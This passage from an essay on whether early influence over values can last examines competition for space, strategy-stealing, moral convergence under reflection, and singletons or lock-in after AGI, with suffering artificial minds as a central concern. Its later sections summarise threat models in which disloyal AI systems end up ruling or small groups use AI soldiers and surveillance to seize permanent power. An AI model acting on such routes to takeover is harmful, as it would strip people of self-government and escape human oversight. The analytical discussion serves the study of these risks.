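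This is a good reason not to extrapolate a trend, but it doesn't show that early events have no lasting effect. Mammals still have the four limbs and backbone that their ancestors acquired hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. A feature can survive selection if it does its holders little harm, or if so much else depends on it that no rival can do without it. But the mammal couldn't have predicted which of its features would last, and people who want to influence the distant future need to predict this as well as have their influence survive. The mammal also couldn't choose what its descendants' tails would look like, while future agents may have some control over their descendants' values. Tomasik accepts that values may one day become permanent, though he expects them to change enormously first.

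### Why concern about suffering may be a handicap

In Bostrom's first scenario, unconscious modules run the universe, so nobody in it can suffer. To people whose main aim is to prevent suffering, the outsourcing therefore does no harm. The danger for them is competition that keeps minds capable of suffering and removes everyone who objects to that suffering.

Some writers on s-risks think that a race to settle space would have this effect, which they call the upside-focused colonist curse. Suppose two groups are competing for the same stars. Both want to fill them with happy lives, but only the first group also counts suffering as bad. It estimates that expanding at full speed would cause three units of suffering for every ten units of good, through its methods and accidents. It therefore slows down to inspect its methods and gives up some of its projects. The second group doesn't count the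 suffering, so it expands at full speed. If this happens repeatedly, most of the universe goes to groups that don't count suffering, and the more a group cares about suffering, the less it gets.

In a race for unclaimed stars, a group can lose more by being cautious than the share formula implies. If it spends a hundred years thinking and then follows its rival in the same direction at the same speed, it reaches every star a hundred years after the rival and finds it occupied. Without a rival, the group would lose almost nothing by waiting, because stars last for billions of years.

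The cautious group could try to expand first and reflect later. That works for questions that can wait until the race is over, such as how to design happy minds. But if worker programs or simulations used in the expansion can suffer, any suffering happens during the race. A group that wants to avoid a terrible war with another civilisation has to prepare before they meet. The cautious group also has more to lose if someone corrupts its values, so it has reason to put more resources into guarding them from the start.

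Members of the cautious group might instead join the faster one and argue for restraint from within. But those who argue hard enough to make a difference slow the group down, which gives it an incentive to remove them. Those who remain are likely to be the ones who don't push hard for restraint.

This argument is plausible about the direction of selection, but it leaves the strength open. The size of the handicap from avoiding suffering depends on how much suffering the most efficient methods of expansion involve, and on how many resources it takes to check for it. If both are very small, other differences between groups will probably matter more. The argument also implies that work done now is more valuable, because if the agents who end up in charge are mostly indifferent to suffering, few people will work on the problem later. But this only follows if the work lasts, and the same selection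 process could undo it.

### Copying the winners' strategy

The main reply is that people with good values can do whatever their competitors do. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considered a world in which an AI with unwanted goals controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. Whatever strategy the AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with the same resources could use a similar one. If the humans divided into 99 such groups, by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans would keep 99 per cent of the total. The influence has to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later how to use it. In terms of the share formula, the claim is that a equals b.

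This requires values to be separable from work. *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, explains the distinction with the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect their children. The guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values that direct it, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith thinks that human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive once technology is advanced enough. But if AI systems did the work and faithfully served human aims, human values could remain competitive without human workers.

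Christiano had made a related point in 2013, which Tomasik (2013) quotes at length in *The Future of Darwinism*. Christiano argued that anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, has an incentive to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers, so natural selection doesn't necessarily reward selfishness, though people tend to assume it does. An altruist who wants to fill the universe with happy people will first compete with selfish rivals for territory, then use it for happy people. On this account, altruists have lost in the past because most evolved creatures act on short-term impulses, so those inclined to help gave away what they should have saved. Selection then favours patience, which altruists can have as easily as anyone.

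Tomasik finds this persuasive up to a point. He agrees that pure altruism may not fall to zero, but he doesn't see how caring about the next million years helps anyone outcompete a corporation that plans competently for the next twenty. Selfish people who expect to live for billions of years would also be as patient as altruists. He expects altruism to remain a minority value. He distinguishes helping those who can help you back, which should thrive under competition because it benefits the helper, from compassion for the powerless, which may not, since a being such as an artificial mind that exists to do one task inside a larger program has nothing to offer in return.

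Christiano lists eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail, and concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful default. The most important failure is that people may not be able to build AI systems that share their aims, in which case they can't copy an opponent whose strategy is to build a very intelligent AI. Another is that people also spend resources on other things. If an AI with 1 per cent of resources spends all of them on the long-term future and humans spend a tenth of theirs, the AI gets about 9 per cent of the influence. He regards this as a one-time loss. Some values may also be easier to persuade people of, so that a crude ideology spreads by argument in a way that a subtle one can't.

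### Races and locusts

Carlsmith thinks we should separate two problems that much of the worry about competition combines. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. Two states may build huge arsenals because each fears the other, although both would rather have small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Groups racing to settle space may burn most of the resources they find in order to get ahead, although all would prefer to go slowly. The remedy is for the parties to make an agreement and keep it. This is often hard, but nobody wants the race, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make credible commitments easier.

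The second problem is a failure of strategy-stealing, where good values are at a disadvantage even if poor coordination wastes nothing. Carlsmith's main example is values he calls "locust-like". Locusts want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would get you to the next one 1 per cent faster. Someone who wants to turn galaxies into happy people, or even paperclips, wouldn't do it, because they want to use the galaxy. Locusts would, and that 1 per cent might decide a close race. Locusts also wouldn't agree to slow down, because they like the burning itself.

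Carlsmith admits that it is "a little cheat-sy" to pick an opponent who enjoys exactly what everyone else wants to avoid. Some possible values are bound to have an advantage over yours, but the ones that actually arise may not. He still sees a gradual pressure towards locusts. Agents need power and resources for almost any purpose, and those who start to want them for their own sake may gain a slight edge, so that selection favours that trait. He also denies that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A population therefore needn't end up with one winner.

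He lists several other handicaps that good values might have:

- Moral rules may forbid lying, cheating or stealing, while opponents do all three.
- The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which some competitors don't mind.
- People with good values may have to protect fragile biological humans, and so have a weak point that others lack.
- Agents who don't care whether their successors share their values save the cost of making sure.
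- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- Agents who reflect less may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

How much this matters depends partly on whether territory in space is much easier to hold than to take. One reader of the published talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that it is, and so expected that leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is less sure. He concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep locusts in check. He is frightened by the idea of anyone having that much control.

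He is also unsure that a future shaped by locusts would be worthless. Locusts would probably be very intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any mind able to model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious too. They might cooperate, since cooperation is often useful, and they might keep changing and diversifying as an ecosystem does, instead of filling the universe with copies of one thing. He compares such a future to nature today, which some people love and others don't. But he thinks that it could also be really bad, and that the chance of this is too high to let competition run unchecked.

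### Which replies fail for suffering

Strategy-stealing works best for people who care about what they do with their winnings, not how they win them. Someone who wants to fill the universe with music can compete exactly as an agent that values only expansion would, and make the music later. But the group's rule restricts methods. If the cheapest way to run a factory is to use artificial minds that suffer, anyone who copies the winning strategy breaks the rule as soon as they start.

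A hard-headed member of the group might accept this. If the race lasts a thousand years and the winners then control the next billion, the suffering caused by copying lasts only a millionth of the time and might let the group relieve far more suffering afterwards. But this depends on the race ending, and on the group still objecting to suffering after benefiting from it for a thousand years. Selection could easily remove the objection, because members who had stopped caring would do slightly better than those waiting for the chance to stop causing suffering.

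Strategy-stealing can also succeed completely without helping the minds that suffer. Bostrom distinguishes agents that die out because others take their resources from agents that survive with a shrinking share. Even a constant share isn't enough to prevent suffering elsewhere. Someone who wants beautiful gardens can be content with 5 per cent of a vast universe, but a group that keeps its 5 per cent free of suffering minds does nothing for those in the other 95 per cent unless it also affects what other people do with their own territory. Christiano also points out that a majority can use strategies that a minority can't copy, such as working mainly with people who share its values.

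The hope that agreements will end wasteful races is weaker too. Parties make agreements to avoid outcomes they all dislike, but a race in which everyone uses suffering workers may suit all the competitors. The workers, who lose, aren't parties to the agreement. An agreement would end the suffering only if some party wanted it to stop and had something to offer the others in exchange.

The group might be able to pay everyone else to use factories without suffering. Suppose that these factories cost 1 per cent more to run, and that the group owns 5 per cent of the world's output. Covering the extra cost for everyone else would take 0.95 per cent of world output, or about a fifth of what the group has, which is a low price for ending the practice everywhere. If the group had to pay it in every generation, though, it would grow more slowly than the people it was paying, and by the share formula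 it would eventually run out of money. A single permanent settlement would avoid this, if it could be enforced. The offer would also invite the kind of extortion that Althaus and Gloor describe.

Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that a locust future might have some value can make it look worse to people whose main concern is suffering. He hopes that consciousness comes with intelligence and so survives competition. This is good news for people who fear an empty universe, but a universe full of conscious minds under constant pressure would probably contain a great deal of suffering. People mainly concerned with suffering would prefer Bostrom's unconscious modules, the outcome the other group dreads.

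A lot depends on whether suffering is useful. If systems that can't suffer learn and work as well as those that can, competition gives nobody a reason to break the rule. If feelings of any kind waste computing power, competition might even achieve the group's aim without the rule. Tomasik suspects that suffering is an important part of learning quickly, in which case minds may suffer even where nobody is competing. Overall, he would be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but he notes that its inhabitants might still choose to simulate the kind of life that evolved on Earth, including its misery.

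## The argument that careful reflection leads to the same values anyway

Early influence could also vanish without selection among agents, if competition has ended and whoever is in charge has plenty of time to think about what matters. If careful thought leads every capable agent to the same view of suffering, then the group that won the rule against suffering minds changed only the starting point of their thinking. These agents would have adopted the rule anyway if reflection makes them compassionate, as optimists expect, and will drop it if reflection makes them stop caring, as pessimists expect.

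### Agreeing, weighing and acting

The claim that agents will converge on suffering combines three predictions, and each adds something to the one before:

1. Agents who reflect will agree that suffering is bad, whoever suffers.
2. They will also agree on how much it counts against other things they value.
3. They will act on what they agree.

Suppose a factory that uses suffering minds produces ten units of good for every three units of suffering. An agent who weights the two equally sees a net gain of seven and builds it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) personally estimates that, given our moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness. At four times the weight, the factory is a net loss of two units, and at ten times it is a loss of 20. Two agents who sincerely believe suffering is bad could therefore disagree about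 building the factory if one gives suffering less than three and a third times the weight of good and the other gives it more.

Agents may also agree that suffering is bad and do nothing about it. Many people today would call factory farms cruel and still buy their products. So the group's work is redundant only if all three predictions hold, at least roughly. The prediction that agents will agree suffering is bad is the easiest of the three to believe, but that agreement alone would protect the fewest minds.

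### Grounds for expecting agreement

Moral progress is the most familiar evidence. Over the past few centuries many societies have abolished slavery, extended civil rights and made women more equal, and even most dictatorships now claim to be democracies. If people changed their minds because they became wiser and better educated, more wisdom and education should take them further in the same direction.

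Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, sets out this argument and others like it, though it concludes that widespread convergence is unlikely. Another of its arguments is that much moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better-informed agents would have fewer such disputes. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from bad reasoning. The essay quotes Bostrom's suggestion that human brains may be so unsuited to philosophy that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. More capable minds might settle questions that we have failed to answer for millennia.

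The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known case for hoping that careful reflection leads people to the same values in *On What Matters* (2011). He claimed that if we all knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences, we would have similar beliefs about what matters. Parfit was a moral realist, meaning he thought there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If clear-headed people went on disagreeing forever, he would have had to doubt that anyone can recognise those facts. Pain was one of his main examples, because he thought everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever else they want.

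Realism explains why agents with different starting points might reach the same moral beliefs, since they would all be responding to the same moral facts. To link those beliefs to action, the argument also needs internalism, the view that anyone who really believes an act is wrong is thereby at least somewhat averse to doing it. If both views are true, an agent that works out that suffering is bad will have some motive to prevent it.

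Careful reflection may also be more likely to produce agreement about suffering than about most moral subjects. A person in agony doesn't need an argument that it is bad. If badness is a property of the experience itself, anyone who has the experience will be inclined to believe it is bad. Forethought thinks that a similar idea about good experiences has some merit but that nobody should be confident in it. The idea also helps least in the cases where the group most needs it. An AI system that has never suffered may lack this kind of knowledge, and a ruler who has suffered knows directly only that his own pain is bad for him. Caring about the pain of a million artificial workers is a further step, which his own experience can't force him to take.

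### Street's argument from evolution

The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that realists can't explain why our values should match the facts about value. We love our children and dislike pain largely because ancestors with these attitudes left more descendants. If our ancestors had lived as lions do, men might find it obvious that they should kill the young of other males. A realist has to say whether these evolved attitudes are related to the facts about value, and Street thinks both answers fail.

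If the evolutionary pressures that shaped our moral attitudes have no relation to the moral facts, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for those attitudes to be right. Reflection couldn't correct them, because we reflect by testing some of our attitudes against others, and evolution influenced all of them. The realist may answer instead that ancestors who could detect moral facts did better than those who couldn't. But this is a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one is that the attitudes helped our ancestors survive and raise young, whether or not they were true. Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

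On this view, agents who start with different values may never come to agree, however well they reason. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent person could want above all to make others suffer and be making no mistake by his own standards. Learning more about his victims' pain would only help him cause it.

She also considers the realist who defends only the claim that pain is bad. If pain is only a sensation, our dislike of it is one more evolved attitude and the original problem returns. If pain is by definition a sensation that the creature having it wants to stop, then its badness depends on an attitude after all. The group could accept the second definition, since it implies that every mind in pain wants its own pain to stop, but it gives the factory owner no reason to care about that pain.

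Some realists reply that survival is in fact good, so selection for survival pushed our attitudes roughly towards the truth. Street's supporters answer that this assumes one of the judgements in question. The dispute is still open, and the group can't settle it before it has to act. But Street's argument applies with more force to artificial minds, because humans at least share an evolutionary history, while developers can give AI systems starting points that no animal ever had.

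### Close relatives that end far apart

Agents who share nearly all their values may still diverge once they can get exactly what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on the dangers of AI, argues that human value is fragile, meaning that a powerful enough agent pursuing a slightly wrong version of our values would create a future with almost nothing of worth in it. He reasons that two standards can agree on every ordinary case only because they were made to fit such cases. An agent that searches everything physically possible for the best result will look far beyond ordinary cases, where the two standards may rank outcomes in unrelated ways.

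Yudkowsky worries mainly about AI systems, and Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning shouldn't apply between one human and another. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that utilitarian, religious and rights-based moralities all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but diverge at the extremes, where the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin and the religious believer sings songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stones. Carlsmith's own example compares classical utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering equally, with negative utilitarians, who give priority to suffering. The two groups often think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first would aim for bliss everywhere and the second would be satisfied with an empty universe.

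He calls the idea that humans would reliably converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and thinks people who rely on it need to argue for it. He still thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips, so he doesn't conclude that everyone else's ideal future would be worthless.

The fragility of value is less of a problem for people who want to prevent suffering than for people who want the best possible future. Very few futures are near the best by anyone's standard, but a great many contain little suffering, including a universe of paperclips and a universe of bare rock. Agents could disagree about which experiences are best and still all refuse to create suffering on a large scale. But they would all need to give suffering enough weight, and classical and negative utilitarians disagree about how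 much weight it should get.

It is also unclear what counts as careful reflection. An official who spends a year reading prisoners' memoirs and then a year studying the economics of prisons may reach different views from one who reads them in the opposite order. Someone has to decide what order, what evidence and how much time make for good reflection. If we choose the method that people would approve of after reflecting, the choice is circular, because a method that turned people into torturers might well win the torturers' approval. If we choose the method they prefer now, their starting points decide the result. Different methods may still lead to many of the same conclusions, and it seems unlikely that many of them would lead ordinary people to want suffering for its own sake. Agreement that suffering is bad is therefore more plausible than agreement on how much it matters.

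### Why widespread convergence looks unlikely

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to bring such a future about. They mean a motivation to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. A woman who fights poverty has this motivation if she would switch to another cause on learning that it mattered more. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of developing this view and motivation.

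They first argue that the agreement we see today is weak evidence that reflection leads people to the same values. People with very different outlooks all want health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once people have plenty of them and turn to what they want for its own sake. People also conform because they are pressured to. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And nobody has reflected for very long, so people whose values would eventually diverge may still agree, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

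Moral progress is also weak evidence that reflection leads to the same values, partly because we judge that progress by the values it produced. Forethought suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies. That would not help them after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all tasks at least as well as humans, because human labour might then have no economic value.

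A more serious problem for the minds in the factory is that past progress came about when wronged groups persuaded, protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do any of this. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and people now kill about 200 million chickens a day. Developers could design artificial minds that never complain about their treatment, so the pressure that helped to end slavery might never arise. If this is how progress works, the record shows that societies learn to respect those who can make trouble, but gives little evidence that they will learn to respect anyone else.

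Superintelligent advisers might make up for this by thinking on everyone's behalf. Each person could have billions of simulated versions of themselves reflect for millions of years and report back. But people might use these advisers as politicians use theirs today, picking ones who share their outlook and asking how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. They might allow only reflection that leaves their religion or their loyalty to biological humans untouched, or hear the results and ignore them. For example, someone who learned that after countless years of thought they would no longer favour their partner over a stranger might go on favouring their partner. An adviser also could not always explain its reasoning in the time available, just as we could not quickly convince a Sumerian priest of 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

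Great wealth might make people more altruistic, since a person runs out of selfish things to buy long before running out of people to help. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this somewhat plausible. But some selfish desires have no limit, such as wanting to own galaxies as collector's items. The very rich also give little away now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that yield. Even those who spend on causes may choose bad ones.

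Their central argument is that convergence fails whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct morality will probably strike most people as strange and demanding. If moral belief moves people to act, many will avoid learning what they would feel obliged to do, as people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may accept the correct view without changing their behaviour. If realism is false, the gap between morality and what each person wants is smaller, but nothing makes different people's values converge. Two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or computers produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. Shared human preferences can't settle such precise questions.

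The argument against convergence without realism is convincing about the best possible future, which it was designed to address. It is less convincing about the simple judgement that suffering is bad, which leaves far fewer details to settle. But agents who apply that judgement must still decide which systems can suffer, and whether an hour of agony is worse than a year of mild distress. If they disagree about which systems can suffer, one agent can consider a program harmless that another considers an atrocity, though both may believe they are following the same rule. The argument from realism applies just as strongly to suffering, because the correct view may require people to give up something profitable.

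### Blockers

Agents who would converge in good conditions may never have those conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the word "blockers" for whatever prevents them, and list four:

- Humanity may go extinct.
- Evolutionary forces may decide the future, so that nobody gets what nearly everyone wants.
- False beliefs about the facts may spread better than true ones, and some may be so infectious that no one who considers them ever gets free of them.
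- There may be an early lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before, so that the people who make the biggest decisions can no longer reach a very good future even if they try.

They add that there may be others nobody has thought of. They leave avoidance of unwelcome arguments off the list because they expect people to do it even in good conditions. That makes it harder to remedy, since longer lives, more wealth and better advisers wouldn't stop it.

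For the group's purposes, the most worrying blocker may be the spread of false beliefs. The belief that artificial minds feel nothing would suit everyone who profits from them, so it might spread even among people who sincerely agree that suffering is bad. Those people would then not extend their concern to artificial minds.

### What each outcome means for early work

Reflection could lead agents to care about suffering, to be indifferent to it, or to reach different values depending on where they started. For each outcome, the table gives made-up probabilities that civilisation exploits suffering minds a million years from now.

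| Where reflection leads | Chance without the group | Chance with the group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern, from any starting point | 2% | 2% | none |
| Unconcern, from any starting point | 90% | 90% | none |
| It depends on the starting point | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

If thoughtful agents all come to care about suffering, early work is unnecessary in the long run, and MacAskill's path dependence condition for lasting influence is not met. The work may still spare many minds from suffering before the agents finish reflecting, which could take centuries. It also remains useful against the blockers.

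If thoughtful agents all stop sharing the group's concern, the group's influence is real but doesn't last. How much the group should regret this depends on whether moral realism is true. A realist who learned that every careful thinker had dropped the concern would have some evidence that it was a mistake. Someone who thinks value depends on attitudes would have no such reason to drop it, and could only regret that the future had gone to people with other values.

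The group makes a lasting difference only if the result of reflection depends on the starting point, and even then drift or selection could erase it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that reflection leads to concern, a 20 per cent chance that it leads to unconcern and a 40 per cent chance that the result depends on the start. The group's expected effect is then 40 per cent of 20 points, or eight points. So someone who thinks convergence is merely likely should scale down the value of early work but not dismiss it. The effect would fall to a fifth of a point only if they were 99 per cent sure that reflection leads to the same result from any starting point.

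Another possibility, which many people expect, is that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. In that case, it would matter greatly whether humans hold power, but less which humans do. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less plausible than either almost no convergence or broad convergence that includes AI systems. They argue that if human preferences can't make humans agree on the details, any agreement must come from something in the world itself, which would presumably affect other minds too.

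They also think people should act mainly as if broad convergence were true, because the future would then be worth more and people could do more to improve it. They imagine someone who holds a billionth of all power in a world without convergence and spends a lifetime multiplying it a hundredfold. This would raise the value of the future by about one part in a million. If there is convergence, spending a lifetime helping civilisation survive and flourish could plausibly raise it by more.

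This reasoning doesn't carry over to people whose main aim is to prevent suffering. If convergence means that agents come to care about suffering, worlds with convergence probably contain much less of it, so these people can prevent the most suffering in worlds where agents' final values depend on their starting points. They also don't need to seize power themselves, only to raise the weight that other powerful agents give to suffering above some threshold.

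### Keeping reflection possible

Even if careful reflection would lead to the same values, someone has to work now to make sure that it happens. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they are. He suggests that in such a state the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral outlooks would flourish, many futures would remain open and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. He thinks getting closer to this state should take priority over aiming at any particular vision of the future.

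But drift, upheaval and competition can end a treaty that protects open debate just as easily as one that protects suffering minds. An open society may be more vulnerable than most because it has to let people argue for closing it.

It does have one advantage over the group's rule, since it needs to last only until the thinking is done. If that takes 1,000 years and the institutions have an even chance of collapsing each century, as in Schwitzgebel's donor example, they have about a one in a thousand chance of lasting long enough. If the risk of collapse is instead 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 37 per cent. If fast artificial minds could finish in ten years, the institutions would have a 93 per cent chance even with Schwitzgebel's odds. The agents would still need some way to hold on to their conclusions afterwards.

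Even if careful reflection leads people to the same values, the optimist still faces the washing-out objection, because unless good conditions for reflection would arise and survive without anyone's help, the optimist also depends on an early influence that lasts.

### Do suffering-focused views fear deliberation?

Some altruists with other values suspect that suffering-focused ethics goes along with a distrust of philosophical deliberation, although people who prioritize suffering might be expected to welcome reflection if they think their view is correct. When one critic raised this suspicion online, a reader sympathetic to suffering-focused ethics objected that Tomasik and his colleagues didn't seem averse to deliberation. The critic answered that people differ over which changes in values count as drift and which result from deliberation they would endorse, and that Tomasik had in the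 past gone unusually far towards treating every change as drift. The critic had also heard, but only second-hand, that such views were fairly common in Tomasik's circle, and allowed that this might be wrong.

The reader then argued that people who think the worst futures matter far more than the best ones have a reason to want others to think about their values now, at least crudely, so that they can decide whether preventing vast suffering should come first. By contrast, the reader said, those who think good and bad futures matter about equally have a reason to advise against firm views on such questions and to work towards a world where everyone can deliberate safely. Both groups can support reflection but disagree about when people should settle on an answer. The reader added that the second approach is better for cooperation, because everyone can work on safe AI that helps with philosophy,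 whatever conclusions they expect to reach.

There is also a more principled reason for caution, which is that people with firm convictions can lose something by deferring to reflection. A common argument says they can't. If all good methods of reflection lead to the same place, people who cling to their present views will miss it, and if the methods lead to different places, none of those is better than another. The second claim is false for someone with a firm conviction. A person who is sure that torture is terrible would lose something they care about by adopting the result of a more or less arbitrary procedure that made them indifferent to it. People who are unsure of their values have less to lose and much to gain from open-ended reflection.

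A member of the group could compromise by reflecting freely on everything except whether suffering matters. But if everyone exempted their favourite conviction from reflection, they would be doing the restricted reflection that Forethought counts as an obstacle to convergence. The group would also have no good answer to a rival who exempted indifference to suffering.

Nobody knows whether people would still give priority to suffering after long deliberation. MacAskill's estimate of four to ten times is one philosopher's present view, and given that estimate he suspects that work on very good futures is generally a higher priority than work on s-risks. But the group's rule could last even if people abandoned the ethics behind it. At a weight of four, a factory is worth running only if it produces more than four units of good for each unit of suffering, so one that produced only two would be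 a clear loss.

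## The reply from a single stable world power

One answer to Schwitzgebel is that a world government, or anything else as powerful, could stop the usual causes of change if it had no rivals that could conquer or outgrow it. If such a power adopted the group's rule against suffering minds, the rule might last as long as the power did.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls this kind of power a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and who gets which territory. A world government on Earth wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

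A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The machine might keep the peace but otherwise go almost unnoticed by the people living under it, who could still pursue many different aims. Bostrom's definition also covers worlds with no central government. He would count all advanced societies as one agency if they came to hold basically the same values. A moral code that everyone had adopted would also count if it required its followers to favour one another and coordinated them well enough.

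The group could try to spread its rule in this last way. Suppose the states in its treaty trade only with states that keep the rule. If breaking the rule raises a state's output by 1 per cent and losing the bloc's trade lowers it by 5 per cent, any state that can't hide a breach does better by joining. This works only while the bloc is big enough that losing its trade outweighs the gain from breaking the rule, and it would work just as well for a code that ignored suffering.

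The argument from selection need not hold under a singleton, because a singleton decides what makes its subjects grow. In the earlier example, holders of the rule grew 1 per cent less per generation than everyone else and eventually almost disappeared. If the singleton took 1 per cent of the resources of everyone who broke the rule, both groups would grow equally fast. If inspectors found only one rule-breaker in ten each generation, a fine of a tenth of their resources would cancel the advantage on average, and a heavier fine would make the rule-breakers dwindle instead. Bostrom calls this reshaping the fitness function.

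### Why earlier powers fell

No state has come close to lasting forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list four reasons for this and argue that each might stop applying after AGI. They don't think the list is complete, but they use it to show that the failures of past states are weak evidence about future ones.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders also cause change just by being there. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. By definition, a single world power has no outsiders to change it, at least until it meets aliens.

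Ageing and death bring in new leaders with new ideas. Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Medicine might end ageing in humans, and AI systems don't age at all. But this may not make regimes last much longer. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, indicates that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power for other reasons.

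New technologies and ways of organising society can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, when a civilisation has made every major invention, and might stop mattering sooner. A new invention changes who rules only if rivals are close enough in strength for it to make the difference, and a power with most of the world's resources could usually adopt the invention itself. AI is an exception, because a ruler may not be able to supervise systems much more capable than its own. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a dominant power might have to ban such systems.

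Internal rebellion usually succeeds when soldiers or police join in or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, rebels would get no such help, and they would have to overcome a far stronger opponent that might be watching everyone. Renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain to watch one person would have cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $88,000 a year, which is more than most countries produce per person. The price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade in the past, and at that pace the cost would be about $400 a year after three decades. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a ruler would need to watch everyone, since it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. MacAskill adds, in Forethought's essay on path dependence, that a ruler who could design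 citizens to approve of the regime wouldn't need to watch them.

So a singleton by itself removes only one of the four causes. Ending the others requires technology that nobody has yet, above all AI systems that reliably share their makers' aims. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a very stable institution is feasible, and they assume that it starts out with uncontested military and economic dominance. If nobody learns to build loyal AI systems, they expect disloyal ones to end up ruling the world. That might also produce a singleton, but the group would have had no part in shaping it.

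### Routes to a single power

Bostrom wrote that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. His main evidence is the long growth in the scale of human organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He adds that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, so another catastrophe might push states further towards unity. Cryptography might make tightly controlled singletons harder to form. The trend is suggestive, but it consists of a handful of steps, and states often merged because they feared a common enemy, which a whole planet doesn't have. The trend also doesn't show when a singleton would form.

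MacAskill gives a reason to expect a singleton fairly soon. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI faster and faster, and he thinks even a small lead could quickly become a decisive advantage. Even if no small group seized control, he would expect one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others.

He thinks such a power could turn temporary control of the world into permanent control. A world government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The rulers wouldn't need to plan to rule forever at first, because an intelligence explosion would produce new weapons and very persuasive new ideologies, and anyone in power would want protection from them at once.

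A few people might also seize power within the leading country. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to do this. Plotters have always needed many other people to obey them, and some refuse, but AI soldiers, police and officials could replace those people. The plotters would still control only one state, which would be a singleton only if it could dominate the others.

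States could also form a singleton by agreement. Two rival powers might draw up a treaty and build an AI system to enforce it. Each would have to prove to the other that all its military and police machines would obey the treaty, which would require much better methods of inspecting AI systems than anyone has now. In return, both would avoid the losses a conflict would bring. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that powers with different values could build AI systems that pursue a compromise between them, and so make promises that none of them could later break. If every major power joined, the result would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, even without conquest. This route suits the group best, because its rule is already in a treaty.

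### Hanson's doubts

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and thought it mixed up two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and keep its values in force, or competition among many agents might settle on whichever values were fittest. The difference matters to the group because early influence can survive in the first case but has little effect in the second.

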